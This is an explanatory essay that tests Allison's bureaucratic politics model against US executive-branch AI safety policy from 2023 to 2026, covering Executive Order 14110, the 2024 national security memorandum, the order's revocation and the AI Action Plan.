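# The bureaucratic politics model and US executive branch policy on AI safety, 2023 to 2026

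## What does the bureaucratic politics model claim, and who are the players in federal AI policy?

The bureaucratic politics model is a political science theory that government actions result from bargaining among officials who hold different posts, want different things and have unequal power. The outcome may be one that none of them wanted. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, set out the model in a 1969 article on the Cuban missile crisis and in a book, *Essence of Decision* (1971). He called it Model III because he presented it alongside two other explanations.

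Since 2023, US presidents have set much of federal AI safety policy through executive action, without waiting for Congress. Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110 in October 2023 and a National Security Memorandum on AI a year later. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and published an AI Action Plan that July. A small unit in the Commerce Department, founded as the AI Safety Institute and since renamed, has tested frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Allison's theory seems a natural fit because many agencies took part, but the two presidents had very different aims, and the policies may simply reflect what each wanted.

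No published study appears to apply the model to US AI policy. The existing research covers missiles, navies and executive orders in general, so applying the model to AI means inferring from the public record.

### Three explanations of one blockade

Allison used three models to explain the American blockade of Cuba in October 1962. Model I treats the government as a single rational actor that weighs the consequences of its options and picks the one that best serves its goals. On this reading, the blockade was a sensible middle course. A protest would have left the Soviet missiles in place, and an invasion or air strike would have killed Soviet soldiers. A blockade showed resolve and gave Moscow time to back down.

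Model II treats government as a collection of large organisations that follow standard procedures, rather than as a single actor. Leaders can choose only from what these organisations already know how to do, so an agency's current behaviour is the best predictor of its behaviour next year. For instance, Kennedy ordered the Navy to move its blockade line closer to Cuba, and participants later wrote that it did. But Allison checked the reported position of the first boarding and concluded that the ships had probably stayed on their original line.

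Model III focuses on the people who lead the organisations. Allison compared the three models to explanations of a chess game by someone who can see only the board. One person might be moving the white pieces, as an observer will assume. The moves might also come from several semi-independent groups, each following its own routine, or from several players who share the pieces, disagree about the game and bargain over every move.

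In this model, players are people whose post or access lets them affect a given decision. They include the president, cabinet secretaries, their staffs, lower-ranking officials and sometimes members of Congress or lobbyists. Their stakes include the national interest as each sees it, programmes they have committed themselves to, and their own careers. A player's power depends on bargaining advantages such as legal authority, expertise or outside backing, on the skill and will to use them, and on whether other players believe the player has both. An action channel is the regular procedure for a type of decision, and it determines who takes part, when they enter and which department carries out the result. Sometimes one group wins outright, but Allison thought the outcome was more often a "resultant", a product of bargaining that no single player chose.

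The model's best-known maxim is that where you stand depends on where you sit. Allison claimed that an official's job very reliably predicts their position on budgets and procurement. For example, nobody was surprised when an admiral called the Air Force's B-36 bomber a bad gamble. But he qualified the claim, because people also bring existing loyalties and convictions to a job.

### Who sits where

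*The White House*, a Center for American Progress survey of executive powers over AI, ranks the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) among the most important White House offices involved. OMB guides federal spending, and one of its branches reviews agencies' significant regulations before they take effect. A February 2025 executive order extended that review to independent regulatory agencies but exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy (Federal Register, 2025).

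The last column of the table applies Allison's maxim to AI. It is inference, a set of guesses to hold against the record.

| Institution | Formal powers | Likely interest in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Advises the president and coordinates agencies; no control over their budgets | American technical leadership; a part in writing strategy |
| National Security Council (NSC) staff | Coordinates defence, intelligence and foreign policy; drafts national security memoranda | Rivals' progress, weapons risks, military use |
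| OMB | Assembles the budget, clears draft orders, reviews regulations, sets rules for agencies' own use of AI | Cost, consistency, the president's programme |
| National Cyber Director | Advises on cyber policy and coordinates it; reviews agencies' cyber budgets | Models that find or exploit software flaws |
| Commerce, with the standards agency NIST | Controls exports; NIST writes voluntary standards and houses the testing centre | Growth of American firms; keeping the testing role |
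| Defense | Buys and uses AI on a very large budget; runs its own tests | Capable systems with few limits on military use |
| Intelligence agencies | Collect secret information; evaluate systems in classified settings | Early access to models; protection against theft |
| Treasury | Imposes sanctions; chairs the review of foreign investment | Financial stability; money flowing to foreign rivals |

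OSTP and OMB both work for the president, but OMB has much more leverage over agencies because they need its support in each budget. An agency can ignore OSTP's advice with few consequences.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can give a named agency a tasking, meaning a specific job, often with a deadline. It can also set up committees and change how agencies buy things. It cannot appropriate money or create legal powers beyond those supplied by the Constitution or a statute. An order that applies to private companies must therefore rely on an existing law, such as the Defense Production Act.

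A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order by signing a new one, without a vote in Congress or a public comment period. Regulations that agencies have already issued under the old order are harder to remove, because the agency must normally go through rulemaking again. Presidents have repeatedly changed the rules for regulatory review by executive order alone. Ronald Reagan centralised the review in OMB, Bill Clinton narrowed it to significant regulations, Biden raised the threshold for significance in 2023, and Trump extended the review to the independent agencies.

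Presidents also issue memoranda, which work much like executive orders. In the Niskanen Center's *Do presidents have the power to act alone*, an interview on the research, the guest reports that a growing share of significant presidential directives are memoranda or similar documents.

A president's signature on an order does not guarantee that agencies will carry it out. In 2020 OMB told agencies to list the statutes under which they could regulate AI. The Department of Health and Human Services did so, but the Center for American Progress found that most other agencies did not. Political scientists once counted orders as a rough measure of presidential power. In *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state*, Kennedy and Rudalevige (2025) looked instead at whether an agency issued a final rule in response.

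The action channel for a draft order is OMB's "central clearance," which Rudalevige (2020) traces to the 1930s. Clearance is the formal consent of an agency or White House office to a draft before it reaches the president. According to a guide on the regulatory law blog Notice & Comment, OMB can circulate a less controversial or urgent draft to everyone at once, and agencies send back legal and policy edits. OMB tends to defer to the drafter and indicates which comments matter and which can be ignored, so controlling the draft is a considerable advantage.

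Agencies often use this channel to shape what the president signs. Rudalevige, in *By Executive Order* (2021), examined more than five hundred orders from the 1930s onward and over two hundred more that officials negotiated but no president issued. He concluded that presidents bargain with the bureaucracy even when they set out to act alone, and that its resistance can delay or stop an order. *The Role of Federal Agencies in Presidential Administration*, published in Notice & Comment, reports that agencies did most of the crafting in about six orders out of ten, and almost all of it in 44 to 49 percent. Orders took from one to 1,646 days to go from start to signature.

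These figures are the best evidence that Allison's account fits executive orders, but they don't show that it fits the famous ones. The sample mixes routine administrative orders with major initiatives, and a president's signature policy on AI could easily be among the other four in ten. Authorship also doesn't establish influence, because an agency may write every word of an order that the president already wanted.

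### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, the White House is preparing an order on testing frontier models. Its strictness can range from 0 (no testing) to 10 (a licence before release). Commerce wants 6, the security staff want 9, and an adviser allied with industry wants 2. Each prefers the option closest to their own number. If the draft fails, the rule stays at the status quo of 0.

Suppose Commerce writes the draft and every player must approve it. The industry ally's preferred position is 2 points from the status quo of 0, so he will accept anything up to 4, which is equally far from his preference, but would block a 5. The security staff would much rather have 4 than 0. Commerce can get at most 4, so it writes 4, a resultant that was nobody's first choice.

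If the ally drafts the text instead, he writes 2, and the others sign because they both prefer 2 to nothing. If Commerce still drafts but the ally is dropped from the clearance list, Commerce writes 6, and the security staff accept that too. The same three people with the same preferences have produced a 4, a 2 and a 6 because the procedure changed.

The starting point matters as much. If an earlier order had set the rule at 6, Commerce would refuse to clear any change, so the ally could not lower it by bargaining and would need a president willing to revoke the order.

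The example's main simplification is that it treats clearance as a veto. No agency has a legal veto over an executive order, so a president who wants a 9 and cares enough to insist can sign a 9.

### Objections and replies

Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, based his criticism on this point. He argued that department heads' preferences are not independent of the president's, because the president appoints them, chooses whose advice to hear, assigns tasks and can dismiss people who resist. Krasner also thought the theory was bad for democracy, since voters cannot sensibly punish a president for what the bureaucracy did. And he doubted the maxim that where officials stand depends on where they sit. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Secretary of Defense took a milder position than the military, and in 1966 and 1967 the Secretary of Defense argued for diplomacy over Vietnam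 while the Secretary of State defended the military.

Krasner conceded a lot by allowing that bureaucracies can decide matters when the president is not paying attention. Later work has developed this into a rough division between what presidents control and what bureaucratic politics explains. Monten and Bennett (2010), in *Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War*, found that the first President Bush dominated the agenda and the big choices, while bureaucratic politics better explained how officials drew up the options, how mid-level careerists behaved and what happened to defence budgets after the war. This is a good reply to Krasner, but it narrows the theory. The narrower theory may still explain much of AI policy, which consists largely of definitions, thresholds and deadlines that no president is likely to read closely.

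*Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond 1992) argues that Model III has so many variables, down to the personalities of the players, that hardly any outcome could count against it. The model also doesn't explain why a president would bargain with people he can fire. Bendor and Hammond could find two reasons: a subordinate may have allies in Congress who can hurt the president, or may know things the president doesn't. Even then, officials who argue may share a goal and disagree only about how to reach it, in which case they will try to persuade each other before they bargain. They also think the Cuban missile crisis fits the model badly, because the blockade seems to have been the option Kennedy favoured.

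Allison and Philip Zelikow rewrote the book in 1999, but Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that the new edition left some of the conceptual problems unresolved. A more promising reply is to accept the criticism and simplify the theory. Bendor and Hammond themselves recommended using a few variables, chiefly authority, expertise and outside support, and pointed out that the order in which an organisation makes its decisions can change the result. The invented example above is a simplified theory of this kind, and it is an improvement because it can be shown to be wrong.

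The strongest evidence against the model comes from the US Navy. *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?* (Rhodes 1994) tested budget outcomes, although people often cite it as showing that posts predict opinions poorly. Naval officers belong to rival communities of aviators, submariners and surface sailors, and insiders had long said that the community of the Navy's top admiral shaped what the Navy bought. Rhodes compared procurement budgets from fiscal 1956 to 1988, controlling for war and the long-run trend, and found that having an aviator in the top job made no significant difference to the share spent on aircraft. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface officer, wrote in his memoirs that he had corrected his predecessors' bias towards aviation, but the aircraft share averaged 34.5 percent under him and 35.5 percent under the three admirals before him, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

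A budget share is a coarse measure, and officials might win on a definition or a deadline without changing it. But Rhodes chose procurement because the theory should have worked best there, so his result should lower confidence that knowing the agencies' interests is enough to predict AI policy.

### What each explanation predicts

If the presidents' own preferences explain federal AI safety policy, the documents should match what each president said he wanted. Policy should change sharply when a new president takes office, but not when only the advisers change.

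If agency routines shape policy, we would expect more continuity. NIST would respond to almost any assignment with voluntary guidance, OMB would respond with a memorandum, and much of the work would continue under a new name after a change of president.

Bargaining should produce conflicting clauses and provisions that partly accommodate an agency's known position. The strongest evidence would be a text that changes when different officials draft or clear it under the same president. Drezner (2000) argues in *Ideas, bureaucratic politics, and the crafting of foreign policy* that offices founded on an idea face a trade-off between surviving and thriving, and that insulation from other bureaucracies affects how they fare. The testing centre was founded on the idea of AI safety and sits inside an old agency with other purposes, so by extension one would expect a fight over that idea even if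 the centre survived.

January 2025 is a poor test of the bureaucratic politics model because the president, the players and the channels all changed in the same week. Decisions within a single presidency are more informative, especially on matters the president gave little attention to.

The evidence for such decisions is thin. Reporters learn about clearance fights mostly from participants who ask for anonymity and have a stake in how the fight looks. Participants can also leak to influence the bargaining. Those who sign their accounts, as Dean Ball did in describing his time at OSTP, are more accountable, but Zumwalt's memoirs show that signed accounts can be unreliable too. The best source would be an archive of drafts and agency comments like the one Rudalevige used. The Presidential Records Act generally closes a president's papers to public requests for five years after he leaves office,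 and he can withhold his aides' confidential advice for up to twelve. Biden's papers open to requests in January 2030 at the earliest. Until then, the public has mostly the final texts, which can look the same whether officials bargained their way to a result or the president wanted it himself.

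## How was Executive Order 14110 made, and did the agencies carry it out?

In March 2023, Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser and the director of OSTP, brought a laptop into the Oval Office to show him what the new AI systems could do, as Levy recounts in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (2024). Biden signed Executive Order 14110 about seven months later, on October 30, 2023. The order assigned work to most of the federal government.

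### Who shaped the draft

Biden seems to have followed the subject closely. According to an Associated Press account in Fortune, his Cabinet discussed AI at two meetings and his science advisory council at two more. His chief of staff, Jeff Zients, recalled him saying, "We can't move at a normal government pace." On the Thursday before the signing, a meeting to finalise the text was scheduled for 30 minutes and lasted 70. These details come from aides who were promoting the order. Even if they are accurate, 70 minutes is not long for a 111-page document, and other people must have settled most of the clauses.

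Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy, was probably the main coordinator. The order gave his post three coordinating jobs: chairing a new AI council, convening a task force on hiring, and overseeing a later memorandum on national security with the national security adviser. The Office of Science and Technology Policy had expertise and access to the president, but a former official there told Statecraft, an interview series on policymaking, that the office tends to be the "little brother" of the National Security Council on technology.

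Among the departments, Commerce and Homeland Security led on national security recommendations, Landers and Barr reported in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (2023). This is a little surprising, since one might expect Defense to lead. Both departments later received many of the order's safety tasks.

Barack Obama was one of two outside contributors who also had influence. He met AI executives, researchers and congressional leaders, and according to an NBC News report relayed by The Blaze, he passed his views to Zients, Reed and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. Obama held no post, but his access is enough to make him a player in Allison's sense.

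The role of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the government, is in dispute. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz wrote that RAND had an outsized part in drafting the order, especially its section on safety and security. He cited reporting by Politico and said that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had acknowledged assisting the White House. According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz opposed the order and had reason to emphasise outside influence, but initial recommendations can matter a great deal if they become the draft that everyone else edits.

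### Was the breadth a design or a resultant?

Politico interpreted the order's scale as a sign of bargaining. In a passage quoted in Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023), it suggested that the White House was trying to "paper over" tension between rival AI factions, some of them influential in the Democratic Party. The Associated Press also reported pressure from labour and civil rights groups.

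Parts of the text fit this reading. The order leaves open how to treat models whose weights anyone can download, and tells Commerce to consult the public and report to the president within 270 days. The section on agencies' own use of AI requires safeguards for people's rights but also discourages agencies from broadly banning generative AI. Those safeguards draw on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document that OSTP had published a year earlier. OSTP could not compel agencies to follow the Blueprint, but through the order it got some of the document's practices into binding rules from OMB.

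A simpler explanation is that Biden asked for a broad order. Zients told ABC News that Biden had directed his team to "pull every lever," and that instruction would produce a long order with something for every office even if nobody bargained. Officials may also have postponed a decision on open models simply because they were uncertain about the risks.

The labelling of AI-generated content is a better test, because Biden personally cared about it. According to the Associated Press, seeing and hearing convincing fakes led him to prioritise it. Yet the order gave Commerce 240 days to report on existing methods, then 180 days to write guidance, and then OMB another 180 days to tell agencies how to label their own official content. If each step took all the time allowed, the last would finish in June 2025, after Biden's term had ended. This looks like a presidential priority that was weakened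 in drafting, but the legal limits on what an order can require of private companies may explain the result just as well.

Most plausibly, Biden chose to have a large order quickly, and his staff and the agencies determined most of its contents. This resembles the division that Monten and Bennett found in the Gulf War, though we can't tell from the final text alone whether the officials bargained over those contents or mostly agreed.

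### How three taskings worked

The order's most forceful instruction gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as large, general models that could pose serious risks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. The requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

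It is hard to know what a model can do before it is trained, so the order used computing power as a provisional threshold. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, but they did not need permission to train or release it. The order also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

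Commerce could replace these numbers but first had to consult State, Defense, Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. None of them had a veto, so Commerce was in a strong position to set the definition.

The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines on managing the risks of generative AI, developing it securely and red-teaming it, in coordination with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. NIST released a first public draft on the misuse of dual-use models in July 2024, according to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024).

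The order linked the tasks it gave NIST and Commerce. Once NIST had issued its red-teaming guidance, companies would have to report the results of tests based on it. Until then, they had to report any testing they had done for certain dangers, including biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication. NIST's voluntary guidance could therefore affect what companies had to disclose, although the order did not require them to run the tests.

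The order gave OMB, working with OSTP, 150 days to issue rules for agencies' own use of AI. Each agency would have to appoint a Chief AI Officer and follow minimum practices for any use that affected people's rights or safety. OMB issued the rules in memorandum M-24-10, and in October 2024 it issued a second memorandum on buying AI. One would expect such memoranda from OMB's routines, but the order had asked for exactly this kind of document.

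The OMB rules exempted national security systems, which Defense and the intelligence agencies presumably welcomed. The drafters may just have followed precedent rather than conceded the exemption in bargaining, because Trump's 2020 order on agencies' use of AI had also exempted defense and intelligence bodies from publishing inventories of their AI.

### The AI Council, and how many taskings there were

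The order created a White House AI Council to coordinate this work. Reed chaired it by virtue of his post, and the order named 28 other members, from the Secretary of Defense to the head of the Small Business Administration. The council had no budget or legal authority over its members. They felt pressure to comply because Reed was close to the president and because they might have to explain a missed deadline in front of colleagues. OMB chaired a separate Chief AI Officers Council, which dealt with agencies' own use of AI. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Desouza, 2026) links that council to the rapid growth in federal spending on AI.

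Published counts of the order's tasks vary widely. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, counted over 100 tasks across more than 50 federal entities. Stanford researchers who built a public tracker counted 150 requirements, and Axios (2024) wrote of "hundreds of deadlines."

The counts differ mostly because they use different units. OMB's guidance could count as one tasking, or as nine, because the order listed nine things the guidance had to cover. The requirement to appoint a Chief AI Officer could count once, or once for every agency. The percentage of the order that agencies completed therefore means little without the list of taskings used to calculate it.

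### What earlier mandates had achieved

The record on earlier AI mandates gave good reason to doubt that agencies would comply. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) examined two of Trump's executive orders on AI, from 2019 and 2020, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. In late 2022 they divided the three texts into 45 requirements and searched public records for evidence that agencies had met each one. They could confirm that agencies had carried out about 27 percent. Agencies had missed the deadlines for another 16 percent, and the status of the remaining 58 percent could not be determined.

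They also found that only five of 41 agencies had published a plan listing their powers to regulate AI, as OMB had required in 2020. The Energy Department's plan had the word "None" in every section. Of 37 large departments and agencies, 21 had not published the required inventory of their AI uses. The housing department published one that listed no uses, although an earlier report had found some.

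The study relied on public documents, so it may have missed work that agencies did privately. The large "unknown" category makes the headline figure look worse than the evidence supports. But agencies had to publish the plans and inventories, so the absence of those documents is much stronger evidence that agencies did not comply.

Lawrence and colleagues blamed a shortage of staff and expertise, weak leadership and vague instructions. Another possible cause is the change of president. The plans were due in May 2021, four months after Trump left office, and agencies had little to gain from finishing work for a former president. The study was not designed to separate these explanations.

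Agencies are probably even less likely to act on non-binding documents. Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024), in *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, searched the public records of 15 departments for responses to OSTP's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Twelve departments had taken steps that matched at least one of its principles, but only five had mentioned it by name. Many of the steps continued earlier work or responded to binding orders, and the researchers found little sign that the Blueprint had caused them.

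That fits OSTP's weak position, but the study looked only for a direct effect on departments. It would have missed the Blueprint's indirect effect through Order 14110 and OMB's rules, which may well have been larger.

### Deadlines met and work left unfinished

The White House reported much better results for Order 14110. In January 2024, it announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that agencies had completed every 90-day action. On the order's first anniversary, it reported in *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) that agencies had completed all of the first year's actions on schedule, "more than one hundred in all."

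The White House was evaluating its own work, and agencies were reporting to the official who chaired the council. Still, the contrast with the earlier mandates is large. Order 14110 had short deadlines, named officials and a sponsor who stayed in office throughout its first year, all of which probably helped.

Meeting the order's deadlines did not necessarily change anything outside government. The order required Commerce to propose a rule under which cloud companies would report foreign customers training powerful models. Commerce did so on time, but a proposal alone did not oblige any company to report. Nine agencies sent the Department of Homeland Security their assessments of AI's risks to critical infrastructure, but completing these assessments doesn't show that infrastructure such as power grids became safer.

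Other tasks in the order did change behaviour. By October 2024, developers had told Commerce about their safety tests, training plans and large computing clusters. Agencies had hired more than 250 AI specialists, and the Energy Department had used new tools to test models for nuclear risks. However, the White House published no measure of whether the reports or the new staff affected later decisions.

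Several pieces of work were incomplete when Biden left office in January 2025:

- Commerce had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make developers' reports quarterly, but had not made it final.
- OMB's guidance on labelling official content was not due until about June 2025.
- The order required four new AI research institutes by April 2025, and the one-year report listed two.
- NIST and Homeland Security still owed reports on their international plans, which the White House had promised for late January.

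The unfinished rule mattered most because a final regulation would have been harder to undo. Commerce had collected reports for a year under an authority that the next president could withdraw by signing an order.

### The 2024 memorandum and the division of testing

The order left national security uses of AI to a separate memorandum. Biden directed his national security staff to develop it, according to CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of reactions from Georgetown University researchers. Sullivan and Reed jointly oversaw the process, so the NSC had a formal role in the drafting and OSTP did not.

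The order required a draft of the national security memorandum on AI to be submitted to the president by late July 2024, and Biden signed the final version on October 24. The order set no deadline for signing, so the three-month gap does not necessarily contradict the White House's claim that every action was on schedule. Hard bargaining or ordinary review could explain the gap. The final document was nearly 40 pages long, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*.

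The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* divided testing of frontier models among agencies by type of risk. Commerce's testing centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, became the main contact for companies and would run voluntary pre-release tests covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act harmfully on their own. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects classified networks, would build classified tests for cyberattacks. The Energy Department would test for nuclear and radiological risks through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

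Expertise explains well why the Department of Energy got the nuclear assignment. A useful test of whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon requires secret knowledge of how to build one, which the department has. The department also had a head start because Order 14110 had already required it to develop tools for evaluating nuclear risks, as Dougall and Ostrowski describe in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (2024).

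The reason for dividing cyber testing between two agencies is less clear. The NSA knows far more about offensive cyber operations than a new office in a standards agency, yet both received a testing role. The reason might be practical, since companies may prefer to share an unreleased model with a civilian office, while some tests must remain secret. But the assignments would also overlap if neither agency would give up its claim.

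Bargaining may have mattered most for biological and chemical risks. In 2023 Homeland Security had the job of evaluating whether AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons. A year later NIST's testing centre had a leading role in testing models for that risk, although NIST had no comparable history in weapons work. The centre did have agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, as MeriTalk's *White House Unveils AI Guidance for National Security, Bolstering AISI* notes, and access to models is both a practical qualification for testing and an advantage in bargaining.

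The division therefore probably reflects both expertise and bargaining. Expertise is the stronger explanation for nuclear risks, while bargaining is more plausible where the roles overlapped or moved. There is no direct evidence of a dispute, and none that Biden chose the testers himself. Official accounts described the result in flattering terms. The White House called the testing centre the core of the government's approach to testing advanced models. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) described Energy and its nuclear agency as "leading work" to understand and reduce the risks.

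## How was the order undone, and who wrote its replacement?

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. He did it in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled many of Biden's decisions on subjects including climate and voting. He put the total at 78 in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, signed that March. The AI order was 59th on the January list, and the section explaining the revocations doesn't mention AI.

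Order 14148 revoked Order 14110, according to Trump's report to Congress, the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). People often credit the revocation to the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which Trump signed three days later. The mistake is understandable because that order's introduction refers to revoking AI policies, but its instructions treat Order 14110 as already revoked.

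### The hardest case for the model

Trump ended Biden's order on his first day in office, a very clear case of presidential preference. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal. Reed, Zients and the other White House officials behind the order left with Biden, and there is no sign that the agencies with tasks under it had any chance to bargain. As in the invented example of the testing rule, the president could undo the old policy without anyone else's agreement.

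Order 14110 was revoked as part of a list, so Trump probably didn't go through it clause by clause, and whoever compiled the list may have cared about it more than he did. But nobody in the new administration is known to have argued for keeping the order, so there seems to have been little bargaining for the bureaucratic politics model to explain.

Revoking the order left in place what agencies had already done under it, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) points out. So in Order 14179, Trump told his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to review those actions and identify any that conflicted with American dominance in AI. He gave the same three officials 180 days to write an action plan and gave OMB 60 days to revise its two memoranda on agencies' use and purchase of AI.

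By July 2025, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was also Secretary of State, held the posts named in the order. Their names appear under the plan's introduction in a copy posted by Chiang.

Order 14179 also set the action channel. The head of OMB and the president's economic and domestic policy advisers were guaranteed a role, but departments took part only if the science and national security advisers considered them relevant. Commerce and Homeland Security, which had done much of the safety work under Biden, had no guaranteed role.

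### How Dean Ball ran the clearances

Within days, OSTP, which Kratsios led, got the main role in writing the plan. It controlled the draft and could decide between agencies' conflicting comments. Dean Ball, a senior policy adviser there, did most of the drafting and later described the process in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*.

By late April 2025 the text was, by his estimate, about 75 percent similar to the final version. He spent the next two and a half months working through it with the agencies. He split the plan up instead of letting the whole government comment on everything, because he feared leaks, delay and objections from career staff he didn't know.

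The plan had several dozen objectives, each with a short paragraph and a set of recommended actions. Ball sent an objective to an agency only if the text named that agency or he thought it had a stake. The agency then saw every action under that objective. He compared this process to running 20 or perhaps 40 clearance processes in parallel. White House offices saw the whole plan about a month before it was finished. Departments saw the whole plan only at the last minute, and even then Ball asked them to clear only their own parts. He also used AI to simulate agencies' likely objections so he would have answers ready.

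If the Energy Department had disliked a passage on chip exports, in an ordinary clearance it could have looked for allies or withheld its consent on power grids until the passage changed. Under Ball's system, it might not have seen the passage until it was too late to make that trade. Commerce, however, saw nearly everything because the plan mentioned it so often, which presumably made it the department best able to bargain.

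Drafting the plan also let Ball decide what to leave out or play down. He thought land was not what limited data centre construction, and he was pleased that the plan put less emphasis on federal land than Biden had. He wanted a section on agriculture but dropped it because he had too few ideas he was confident in. These choices are hard to trace to the president's preferences, since Ball described the president's objective simply as American AI dominance. They also look more like the decisions of an author with a lot of freedom than the resultants of bargaining.

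### A plan that bound nobody

The White House published the 28-page plan on July 23, 2025. It contained more than 90 recommendations, or 103 by the count in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025), in *President Trump's AI Action Plan*, pointed out that the plan did not require agencies to carry out any of them. This made clearance easier, since an agency gives up little by agreeing to advice, but it also let agencies agree and then do nothing.

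Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan, and these did go through ordinary clearance. One requires agencies to buy only language models that are accurate and ideologically neutral. OMB had 120 days to issue guidance, and agencies had another 90 to adopt procedures, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The administration therefore used binding instructions for a few matters and advice for the rest. Ball thought that agencies carry out only the provisions that have deadlines.

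For everything else, OSTP had to rely on persuasion. Ball visited agencies in person so that the plan would not surprise their leaders, and the president, the vice president and five cabinet secretaries took part in the launch. If an agency still stalled, the remedy was a call to the president's chief of staff. OSTP had only 25 or 30 people when Ball left, and former staff had told him it had about 150 under Biden. He considered the intelligence agencies among the hardest to move, and said his lack of experience with such work was partly why he left.

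A year later, the Wilson Center found progress on a majority of the recommendations, although delivery on infrastructure, energy, procurement and exports was still under way. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* reported that several recommendations had become working programmes. "Progress" is an undemanding standard, and agencies might have done some of this work anyway. The plan also did not bind the White House. Whitford and Dress (2026) reported in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House had veered from the plan in responding to security vulnerabilities.

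### OSTP and the National Security Council

Ball called OSTP the "little brother" of the NSC, which usually has far more staff and more power. When Rubio reorganised the NSC in late May 2025, many of the technology matters the two offices had shared passed to OSTP by default, and anything related to AI went to Ball. He might, for example, inherit a half-finished executive order and have to circulate it among the agencies.

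Ball thought this raised OSTP's standing inside the White House but may have weakened it against the departments. When all the president's senior advisers support a position, even a cabinet secretary finds it hard to resist them. When the NSC stopped taking part, OSTP lost its most powerful ally. Trump also preferred to govern through cabinet secretaries he knew well. Ball said the White House generally let Commerce write its own rules.

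This part of Ball's account gives Allison the most support. OSTP's power depended on its allies, and it changed under the same president because an official reorganised a different office. However, most of the plan existed a month before the reorganisation, so the change cannot explain much of what the plan recommends. It more likely affected how well OSTP could get the plan carried out.

### How far to trust Ball

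Ball said of relations with the NSC that "there was never any fighting or turf wars." If that is accurate, it counts against the bureaucratic politics model. He had reasons to be generous, since he wrote the plan and admired the people he worked for. His account also contains at least one mistake, because he said the order that called for the plan had revoked Biden's order. But an official who wanted credit could have described disputes he had won, and Ball mostly didn't.

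Some of what he described does look like bureaucratic politics. He received memos that gave him two hours to clear a recommendation, without the background he needed to judge it. He said officials sometimes classify a discussion to keep others out. He also designed his own clearance process to limit interference, which suggests he expected some.

A defender of the model could reply that agencies had no reason to fight over a plan that couldn't bind them. This may well be true, but if both conflict and harmony support the model, Bendor and Hammond were right that hardly any outcome could count against it.

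A simpler explanation, consistent with Krasner's argument, is that Trump had hired people who agreed with him. Ball recalled that the White House personnel office tested whether candidates could predict the president's position on an issue, even one they had never discussed with him.

### What ended and what lasted

| Policy | What it rested on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports to Commerce | Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act | Ended with the order |
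| OMB's rules for agencies' AI | Order 14110 and a 2020 statute | Replaced in April 2025, with most requirements intact |
| Chief AI officers | Order 14110 and OMB's rules | Kept, with more emphasis on adoption |
| NIST's AI risk framework | NIST's work before the order | Kept, with a recommendation to revise it |
| 2024 national security memorandum | Biden's signature | Lasted until June 2026 |

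No published study appears to test why some of these policies survived, so the explanations here are inferences from the texts.

The developers' reports were the most important loss for AI safety. Commerce had not finished the rule that might have preserved them, and the Action Plan recommends working with developers on security without restoring mandatory reports. The president's preference is enough to explain this loss.

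OMB's rules changed much less, and Brookings found the continuity "more striking than the change." OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), issued ten days after the 60-day deadline, still required agencies to name a chief AI officer, publish an inventory of their AI and test high-impact systems before using them. Agencies had to stop using any system whose risks they could not adequately reduce. OMB merged the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories into one, and moved the compliance deadline from December 2024 to April 2026.

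*One Bad NOFO* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) found that the 2025 rules, like the 2024 rules, did not cover federal grants, although advocacy groups had asked OMB to include them in the 2024 version.

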